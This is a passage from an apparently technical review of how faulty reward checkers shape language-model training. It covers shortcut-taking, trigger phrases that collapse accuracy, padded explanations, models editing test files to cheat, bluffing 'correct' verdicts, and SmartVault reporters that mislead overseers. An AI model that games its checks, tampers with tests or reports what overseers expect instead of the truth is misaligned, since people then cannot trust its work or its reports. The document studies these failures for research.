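| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 3% | 368 |
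| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumably not | 1% | 0 |

Helff and colleagues classed eight models as trained without RLVR, and none of them took shortcuts. This suggests, but cannot show, that RLVR caused the shortcuts in the others. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and those models also differ in size, age and training data. Two OLMo models that certainly had RLVR training, the 32B one in the table and a 7B one, took no shortcuts. The Ministral models wrote syntactically valid answers only about half the time, so they had fewer chances to pass any check. GPT-5 mini took 0, 32 and 83 shortcuts at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so the amount of reasoning matters as well as the training. The best comparison among the released models is between the two 32B OLMo models, which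 differ mainly in that OLMo-3.1 had more RLVR training. OLMo-3.1 took 13 shortcuts and the other model took none.

Helff and colleagues avoided these problems with a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the renaming checker, keeping everything else the same. With the usual checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the usual score kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The experiment had only one run of each kind, on one fairly small model, but the difference is large, and apart from chance, only the checker could have caused it.

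### Why random errors slow learning and systematic errors redirect it

A list of train names passes the checker on every puzzle, so a model can learn it as a habit. Many checker errors are less consistent. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and *systematic* if it depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as whether the answer contains a certain word.

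An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A model can either work carefully, which gives the right answer 60% of the time, or write a stock phrase and then guess, which is right 5% of the time. The table shows the average reward for each method under three checkers.

| Checker | Careful working | Phrase and guess | Lead of careful working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.55 |
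| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 0.68 | 0.24 | +0.44 |
| Accepts any answer with the phrase | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.40 |

Random errors shrink the lead by a fifth. Because the effect of training on the odds depends on the amount of training times the lead, the model needs 1.25 times as much training to reach the same odds. The systematic error reverses the lead, so more training makes matters worse. If the model starts by using the phrase in 5% of its answers, the systematic checker at first accepts only 11% of wrong answers, against 20% for the random one. Its error rate rises only once the model has learned to use the phrase more often.

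*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tests random errors by training Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up, the researchers reversed the test results for the whole group of answers with a fixed probability. A reversal flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a 20% reversal rate the average advantage keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Late in training, the model's score on 90 other problems was within 0.01 of the 0.890 that clean training gave, at every tested rate up to 20%. It was about 0.02 lower at 30%, and much lower at 40% and above. The confidence interval at 20% runs from 0.029 worse to 0.018 better, so a modest loss is possible.

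Reversing the results of single answers did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score averaged 0.864 with single reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, although this difference is based on few runs. Single reversals can change the ranking within a group. If one answer in a group of eight is right and each verdict flips with a probability of 10%, at least one of the seven wrong answers passes in about half of the groups. But a different wrong answer passes each time, so no particular mistake gains a lasting advantage.

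The same study also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether a program would pass them. Such a judge repeats the same kinds of mistake. With a 4B judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose. The best score with a 30B judge was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Each judge had one run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates, so the cause of the decline is uncertain. The researchers say their results do not establish robustness to persistent biases.

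### Correcting for a known error rate

If the errors are random, a developer who knows how often they occur can compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two ways of doing this. Both use the checker's false-negative rate $\rho^-$. The *backward correction* also needs its false-positive rate $\rho^+$. It replaces the observed reward $\tilde{r}$ with

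$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

For the earlier checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, an accepted answer now gets a reward of about 1.29 and a rejected one about −0.14. Correct answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, so the checker's errors cancel on average. But the division makes individual rewards more variable, and the variability grows as the checker makes more errors.

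The *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho^-$. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by $\rho^-$ and for a rejected one by $\rho^- - 1$ (here 0.2 and −0.8). The multiplier then averages 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training makes wrong answers less likely. On average, this moves the model in the same direction as accurate rewards would.

The backward correction only rescales a reward that takes two values, so GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected rewards directly into the update. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they use a small language model to recheck a sample of the rejected answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the forward correction raised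 the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

Both derivations assume that the error rates do not depend on the answer's content. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real checkers break this assumption, for example when a stock phrase makes a judge more lenient. The invented checker that accepts any answer with the phrase has an overall false-positive rate of 11% at the start. Subtracting this from every reward would still leave answers with the phrase earning more on average than answers without it.

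### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues planted different errors in an otherwise exact checker to see how each affected training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a variant of GRPO. Both models got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with the exact checker.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
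| --- | --- |
| Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50% | Slower learning, mostly reaching a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stalls below the exact checker's level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the exact checker's level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

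The two keyword errors differ only in the word, but the model used the two words differently. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then worked through the sum, usually correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, every answer passed and learning stopped. With "python", the model wrote a short program and made up its output. On the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it invented a result of about −33.054. *Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracy of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

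To measure the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a phrase as the average advantage that an exact checker would have given to the answers containing it. It is positive if those answers are right more often than others to the same questions. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out, because they seldom appeared in right answers. So a flaw in a checker does harm only if the model already has some tendency towards the behaviour that exploits it. In language models, this tendency corresponds to the head start in the equations of Moya and colleagues.

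A checker's error rate before training predicted little about how well training would go. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted near misses on either side of the right answer and halved the accepted range, so that it accepted them on only one side. The new checker accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with it went worse, probably because it pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

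Errors that reject correct answers did less lasting damage. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. These workarounds were compatible with doing the task, and both models then got better at the sums.

Using the exact checker on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. Occasional exact checks can therefore restore accuracy without removing the habit learned from the faulty checker.

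### Finding the dangerous faults in advance

The collapses raise the question of whether a developer could tell a harmless fault from a dangerous one before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task whose true reward they could compute exactly. A small program decides whether to allow or block an action by a software agent, using ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the target website. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine the decision. The model has to explain a decision, and its true score depends on whether it cites the features that matter and leaves out those that don't.

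They then degraded this checker in seven ways and trained a 4B model for 150 steps on each version. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on decision programs not used in training. Before training, they measured each checker's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The table shows the exact checker and five of the degraded ones, with two results where there were two runs.

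| Checker used for training | Selection error | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks that the explanation cites the features that matter, ignoring extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of cited or uncited features at random | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
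| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |

The model exploited the two checkers that ignored extra features by padding its explanations. Under the "enough to fix the decision" check, it came to cite seven or eight features, in one case eight when three were enough to fix the decision. That checker gave the trained model 0.940, but its true score on the same test was 0.667. The check on the decision alone failed for a different reason. Nearly every answer had the right decision, so the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 updates provided no training signal.

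The two remaining degraded checkers did little or no harm. One worked from an outdated copy of the decision program, and the other used a language model to read the explanations. Both misjudged how good an explanation was, but they were mostly right about which of two was better, and GRPO depends on that ranking. A systematic error is therefore dangerous only if it changes the ranking and the model can find a behaviour that benefits from the change. The random misreadings hurt more than the noise rates in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* would suggest, but the rates are not comparable, because misreading each of ten features with a probability of 15% spoils about 80% of the explanations.

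Arunkumar and colleagues also found that a checker that overrates explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as one that underrates them, for the same selection error and the same share of useful updates. They fitted this formula to runs they had already completed, then repeated the work with different software, two models and several settings. The padding recurred, and the check that ignored extra features lowered the true score in all ten new runs, by more than twice the standard error in seven. The loss was 0.218 in the original experiment but only between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The audit seems to identify which checkers are risky, but not how much they will lower the true score.

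### Leaky tests that did little harm

Researchers planted the errors in most of these experiments, but the tests that developers use also have gaps. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified provided almost no evidence about wrong patches that the tests accept. *Checking the Checkers* cites work by Rajan, who used an automated attacker to search for such patches. The attacker found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

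Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how such gaps affect a model in training. MBPP is a set of simple Python problems with about three tests each, and a related project supplies about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5B coding model twice on the same 250 problems, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the extra ones, and ran this pair with five random seeds. Zhang then used the extra tests to grade both versions on 292 other problems. Zhang preregistered the plan, including the rule that a difference of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as no worse.

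The model trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward but scored only 0.20 points lower on the other problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 on that gap. Its reward was inflated, but its ability was not noticeably damaged. However, both versions improved by only two to three points on the held-out MBPP problems and by less than two on a second benchmark. Because there was little learning for a faulty reward to disrupt, the result is weaker evidence about longer training or larger models.

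Zhang audited all 2,821 answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, to check whether the accepted errors were real. Only 47.57% were clearly wrong programs. In the rest, the extra tests were at fault, the inputs broke the rules of the task, or a program ran out of time. The share of clearly wrong programs fell from 68.84% under the first version of the audit rules as reviewers found more faults in the extra tests. The extra tests were therefore a rather unreliable way to check the original ones, which is a practical example of the regress of checkers and audits.

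Training with the original tests neither removed these errors nor made the model rely on them more. Their share of the rewarded answers was as high at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. On the problem that supplied the most accepted errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. This may explain why the result differed from the train puzzles, where a list of names works on every puzzle. A bug in one sorting function does not help with the next problem, so there was no common habit for the reward to strengthen.

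Two other small models gave similar results, and the accepted errors still did not grow in runs twice as long. The evidence against growth is good for one of those models but weak for the other, where Zhang estimates a roughly 63% chance that the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points over the run.

Sixteen trial answers per problem from the untrained model were enough to predict on which problems the checker would reward wrong answers. On the problems flagged this way, 45.9% of rewarded answers failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

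### When the model can edit the tests

In all these experiments, the model could only write answers. Programming agents can often change files, including the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built a small version of this situation in *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 2, 3 and 7 to reach 13 (2 × 3 + 7). It works with a solution file and a test file, and the training reward depends on whether the tests pass. A separate calculation checks the expression, and if the tests pass but the expression is wrong, the model has cheated.

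Whether models learned to cheat depended heavily on their earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. It also tested six models that had first been trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. At the peak, they cheated on 80% to 90% of answers. The other four, including a Llama model, cheated little or not at all.

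*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same task with a set of demonstrations, 10% of which contain cheating. A model rewarded only for passing the tests soon learned to exploit them. When the researchers added a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations, the model cheated very little and nearly matched one trained on the exact reward. They caution that this prevents cheating only when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour.

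### How far the findings agree

*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies published up to September 2026, concludes that the type of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but they also lower final accuracy when the training budget is limited or a KL penalty is used. Errors that the model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the model cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a bounded effect. The experiments above fit this account, including the apparently conflicting results of Zhang and of Helff and colleagues.

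The review uses the same distinction to reconcile the claim that an imperfect checker is good enough with a study in which Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with the model's own wrong answers. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, this lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when a tenth of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction of Cai and colleagues failed on these labels, even with the true error rates. This experiment comes closest of all to an answer key that records a shared false belief, because the labels reward mistakes the model was already inclined to make.

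In one set of experiments, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard mathematics test, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Some researchers attribute Qwen's gain to a side effect of the way GRPO limits its updates. Others think the model had seen the test, because it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A third group points to how strong the model was before training. Whichever is right, a higher score after RLVR is not enough to show that the model learned anything from the checker's verdicts.

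The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematics tasks. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on that mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed. The review found no training experiments with faulty checkers on long tasks that involve using tools. Like school arithmetic, the tasks involving trains, decimal sums, short programs and access rules include hardly any disputed questions, so the experiments can distinguish a truth-tracker from an acceptance-tracker but not from a simulator of careful people.

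## When a checker can confirm only one of two answers

Better checkers would have removed most of the faults in those experiments, but testing a program has a limit that more tests cannot remove. One failing input proves that a program is wrong, but passing inputs prove it right only if they cover every possible input. If a model reviewing a function answers "buggy" and names an input on which the function fails, a checker can run the function on that input and confirm the failure. If the model answers "correct", a checker can report only that it found no bug.

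When a checker can confirm only one of two answers, only that answer's reward depends on whether it is true, and the developer has to decide how to reward the other. Tests, for example, can confirm that a program is buggy but not that it is correct. If the model is rewarded only for confirmed counterexamples, neither answer is rewarded on a working program, so training never encourages the model to call it correct. Answering "buggy" is sometimes rewarded on faulty programs, and because these updates all change the same parameters, the habit can spread to working programs. If "correct" is also rewarded whenever no test fails, the model is rewarded for calling a faulty program correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

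A proof assistant avoids this choice if someone has formally specified what the program should do and the model can prove that the program does it. Most programming tasks come with tests but no formal specification.

Bottman and Oblomkov studied what happens when the answer the checker can't confirm earns a reward anyway. They call the verdict "correct" on a faulty program a *bluff*, and the verdict "buggy" with a counterexample an *attempt*. A bluff always earns its reward, while an attempt earns one only if the counterexample works.

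### Three tasks with a safe answer

Bottman and Oblomkov's code task uses the MBPP problems. Half of the functions are correct, and the other half each contain a single change that makes them fail a hidden test. For example, one function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1)d, but its altered copy computes a + (n − 2)d. For a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the original returns 9 and the copy returns 7, so the checker accepts that call as a counterexample. They deliberately left the hidden tests, which would have exposed every altered function, out of the reward, so that each altered function represents one whose fault the tests miss.

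The second task uses Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and rules, and asks whether a goal follows from them. For example, if p1 and p2 are facts, one rule derives p3 from them, and another derives p4 from p3, then p4 follows. If the second rule needs p6 instead of p3, and nothing derives p6, then p4 does not follow. The model can support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that does follow. A checker can confirm both, but Bottman and Oblomkov still rewarded "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the code problem in a setting where they could generate unlimited examples.

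In the third task, the model answers a school word problem with a number or with "I don't know". A right number earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong number earns −λ. Adding λ to all three rewards doesn't change the differences between them, so in effect the safe answer, "I don't know", earns λ, a right number earns 1 + λ, and a wrong number earns 0. The bluff here is to say "I don't know" to a problem that the model can solve.

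### The break-even point

In all three tasks the safe answer earns a certain reward $b$. An attempt earns $r$ if the checker accepts it, which happens with probability $p$, so it earns $pr$ on average. Attempts should survive training if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Suppose a model finds a valid counterexample in 60% of attempts, a failed attempt earns nothing, and bluffing that no counterexample exists earns 1. If a valid counterexample earns 1.5, an attempt averages 0.9, which is less than the bluff earns. If it earns 2, an attempt averages 1.2, which is more. The break-even reward is about 1.67. A developer could therefore reward a confirmed answer 50% more than an unconfirmed one and still train the model to stop looking for counterexamples.

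This difference in averages determines whether GRPO pushes the model towards bluffing or attempting. Bottman and Oblomkov used a version that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, a counterexample reward of 1.5 gives bluffs an average advantage of +0.05 and attempts −0.05. With a reward of 2, attempts average +0.10 and bluffs −0.10.

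To test the rule, they measured $p$ before training and then trained models with $pr/b$ set to values above and below 1. They define honesty as the share of faulty programs that the model calls buggy, or the equivalent in the other tasks. A run survived if honesty ended at 60% or more and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. For each of five starting models, the table gives the two values of $pr/b$ between which the measured threshold lies.

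| Task and starting model | $p$ | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datalog, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen 3B coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Word problems, Qwen 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, so the simple rule works well as a sufficient condition. It is less exact as a threshold, because two of the models avoided collapse at ratios slightly below 1, and the code models needed a ratio well above 1 to end at 60%.

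### The pull of the working programs

The simple rule covers only faulty programs, but the code models also trained on working ones. For a working program, "correct" is the right verdict and earns $b$, while "buggy" earns nothing. Training on working programs therefore pushes the model towards answering "correct", and because the model uses much of the same computation to judge every program, it also becomes more likely to call faulty programs correct.

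Let $h$ be the probability that the model answers "buggy" on a given program. The push from that program is proportional to $h(1-h)$ times the difference in average reward between the two verdicts. The factor $h(1-h)$ is largest when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same verdict, because a group of identical verdicts gives GRPO nothing to compare. Averaging the effect of one program's update on another, Bottman and Oblomkov find that a training step raises honesty when

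$$\frac{r}{b}\,\tilde{p} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ stands for the pull of the working programs:

$$\kappa = s \cdot \frac{c}{b} \cdot \frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

$W_t$ is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the faulty programs, and $W_o$ is the sum over the working ones. The average $\tilde{p}$ gives more weight to faulty programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. On working programs, $c$ is how much lower the reward is for "buggy" than for "correct", which is $b$ in the code task. The coupling $s$ measures how strongly an update on working programs changes the verdict on faulty ones, relative to the effect of faulty programs on one another. It was 0.89 for the Qwen coder and 0.99 for Phi, so each model's verdicts on the two kinds of program moved almost together.

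In the earlier example with a counterexample worth 2, each faulty program pushes towards "buggy" with a strength of 0.2 and each working program towards "correct" with a strength of 1. If the model is equally uncertain about both kinds and $s$ is 1, then $\kappa$ is 1. The ratio of 1.2 is below 2, so bluffing increases at first. As the model becomes more certain about the working programs, their push weakens. By the time $W_o$ is a tenth of $W_t$, $\kappa$ is 0.1, and the ratio of 1.2 is high enough for honesty to increase.

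This explains an early dip in the training runs, which would have led a developer who stopped the run early to conclude that the reward had failed. On Datalog with two-step proofs, at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The code models fell much further. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder went from calling 66% of faulty programs buggy to calling none of them buggy, and recovered only to 39% by the end of training at step 100.

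When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the working programs from training, the dip disappeared. After ten steps the Qwen coder called 92% of faulty programs buggy, compared with 26% in the run that included working programs. But by step 30 it also called every working program buggy, although it had called 80% of them correct before training. The same could happen if answering "correct" earned no reward, because working programs would then have no effect on training.

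Raising the reward for counterexamples has a similar side effect. Training on faulty programs also pushes the models to call working programs faulty, and above a certain ratio this push outweighs the opposing one from the working programs. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated this ceiling from couplings measured before training, and it was about 2.2 for both code models. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of working programs correct after 100 steps, about as many as before. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct. Honesty rises from the first step only above a ratio of about 2.1, so the usable range on the code task is narrow, from about 2.1 to 2.2.

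### Paying for improvement

The measured threshold for Datalog with two-step proofs was below 1 because the success rate $p$ changes during training. Under a checker, only valid attempts earn a reward, so the model gets better at making them. If $p$ rises above $b/r$ before bluffs have replaced the attempts, the model returns to answering honestly.

To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewarded the honest verdict at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the certificate was valid. Attempts therefore earned the same on average as they did with the checker at the start of training, but improving them earned nothing extra. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest after 160 steps, while all four with the lottery ended at 1% or less. With the checker,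 the success rate on new problems had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which brought the ratio to about 1.06.

A lottery is an extreme version of a rater who approves a fixed share of certificates without being able to tell which are valid. The comparison therefore supports part of the original case for checked rewards. Two rewards with the same average can train different behaviour if only one depends on whether the answer is right.

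The advantage is limited because improvement takes time. At a ratio of 0.80, honesty on this task fell to 2% or less within 40 steps even with the checker, and none of the runs recovered.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous reward for valid certificates and cutting it once the model has improved. If the model in the earlier example raises its success rate from 60% to 75%, a counterexample worth 1.5 earns 1.125 on average, so it now beats the bluff. They tried this on the harder Datalog task. They first rewarded the model only for valid certificates, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%, then switched to rewards that had put the original model at a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. The original model, trained with those rewards from the start, fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20%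 and 47%. They tested the schedule only on Datalog, where high rewards did little harm to the other verdict, so it may work less well on code.

The collapsed Datalog models still held information about which goals were derivable, though their answers mostly no longer reflected it. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the two-step task. In a random pair with one derivable and one underivable goal, the probe still gave the derivable one the higher score 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores for underivable goals had shifted upwards, and with its original cutoff the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, the same mistake the models now made. These models are not truth-trackers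 in the sense used here, because the term describes what a model answers, not what it represents. Evidence that a model represents the truth therefore does not show that its training rewarded truthful answers.

### How far these results reach

The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps. Most endpoints of the measured ranges come from a single run, as does every result on the code task. The training also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that including it would lower the break-even point for the easier Datalog task to $r = b$, a ratio of 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

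The experimenters also chose to leave the reward unchecked. On Datalog, rewarding only valid certificates kept the models between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout. A real code reward would run some tests before rewarding the answer "correct". If the tests caught 80% of the faulty programs, a bluff worth 1 would earn 0.2 on average, much less than even a counterexample worth 1.5. But the faults that the tests miss are probably also ones for which the model struggles to find a counterexample. If the model can recognise such programs, the bluff earns its full reward exactly where an attempt to find a counterexample is least likely to succeed.

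### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

"I don't know" is another answer that an ordinary checker cannot confirm, because an answer key for the bridge contains the year it opened, not what the model knows. Most grading gives the answer no credit, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that under such grading abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. In the break-even rule, $b$ is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

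*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about benchmarks, whose scores influence which models developers build and release. One example comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

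A checked reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else has the same effect in training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that if an abstention and a wrong answer in the same group receive the same reward, GRPO gives neither an advantage over the other. In their experiments with this reward, abstention soon fell to nearly zero. A three-way reward, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, kept a meaningful amount of abstention. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *TIAR* that switching to the three-way reward reduced hallucinations by 19.1%.

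The size of the penalty determines how confident a model must be for guessing to raise its expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with confidence $q$ then earns $q - 3(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds 0.75. Giving 75% credit for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. The rule has to appear in the question, because without it the model cannot know whether to guess.

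Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Stronger incentives can make a model abstain on everything. With a penalty four times the break-even value, Bottman and Oblomkov's word-problem model answered "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including every one it had solved in all eight tries before training. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trace a similar collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups are common early in training, and the abstentions in them always get a positive advantage. Once the model abstains on everything, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

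Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why the KL penalty may fail to stop a model from learning to abstain on everything. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a correct answer scores 1, a mistake −3 and an abstention 0. Answering everything then earns −0.2 on average, and abstaining on everything earns 0. The model would earn more than either by answering only the questions it is more than 75% likely to get right, but because questions share parameters, the push towards abstaining affects those questions too. If the model answers with probability $P$, both the reward's push and the KL penalty's pull back towards the original model are multiplied by $P(1-P)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull back towards answering weakens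 as the model answers less often. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.2 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the effect of the penalty for a wrong answer. If a group of sixteen contains one answer and fifteen abstentions, the answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make the model answer only above 82% confidence, but once answers are rare, the update favours answering above 50%. The model could first abstain too much and then guess too readily on the few questions it still tries.

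Both problems arise because the reward for abstaining does not depend on whether the model could have answered. A developer can check that during training by sampling the model's answers to the same question, and Pan and colleagues base their reward for abstaining on the accuracy of those samples. Che and colleagues instead require an answer and a stated confidence every time. Unlike "I don't know", a stated confidence can be scored against the answer key over many questions. They score the confidence with a strictly proper scoring rule and the answer with a separate reward, and the deployed system withholds any answer whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. In their experiments on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this raised the share of questions answered, the accuracy and the reliability of the stated confidence together.

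## What a perfect checker would still leave undecided

Suppose a developer had a checker that could correctly judge any answer to any question in the training set. A human-belief simulator would then lose reward on every disputed question, and a model that games a short list of tests would lose reward on every faulty program. But a learner would not have to be a truth-tracker to earn full reward. It would only have to answer the training questions correctly, whatever rule produced its answers.

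Christiano and colleagues worked through this problem for the SmartVault, whose reporter answers questions about a diamond that a thief may have replaced with a fake. They treat the search for a solution as a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker looks for a possible situation where that training produces a bad one. Three of the builder's proposals supply better labels. Each penalises the bad reporter that survived the previous proposal, but the breaker then finds a more capable bad reporter.

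### Better labels and better simulators

To make the game concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people who label scenes both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's net might have one for what occupies each point in space. A human simulator uses the human net to work out its answers.

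The builder first takes labels from the trusted operator who tampers with the vault. As the example of the hundred software weaknesses showed, these labels penalise a simulator of an ordinary observer but not a reporter that draws the best possible inferences in the human net. That reporter fails later, on an attack that relies on physics no person knows. A human operator could carry out such an attack only by accident, and would be as surprised as anyone watching. A reporter that has learned to predict the operator's labels would therefore say that the diamond is safe.

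Next, the builder improves the human net itself. AI assistants help people run experiments and test hypotheses, and the operator uses the new knowledge to plan tricks that nobody could have planned before. A reporter limited to the old concepts gets those scenes wrong. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. But the predictor learned by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and this may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than science needs. For example, they think a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does could easily take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. They want a method that adds little computation to training the system, so the surviving reporter is the one that draws the best inferences in the best human net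 possible within that limit.

In the last proposal, an automated search looks for the changes to the human net that would make people's predictions most accurate, and people adopt those changes. The most accurate net may contain no variable for a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could forecast the footage very well but still be unable to label a scene "diamond gone". Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing over the code that runs our universe, with enough computing power to run it and a program that turns it into video. People might eventually find the diamond in the code, and the match might then be obvious. But Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise the right match in any net, and they don't have one. Without it, people can only label some scenes and hope that training finds the translator.

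| Who labels the scenes | Bad reporter that loses reward | Bad reporter that can keep full reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An observer of easy scenes | One that misreads easy scenes | A simulator of the observer |
| An operator who knows the trick | A simulator of the observer | Best inference in the human net |
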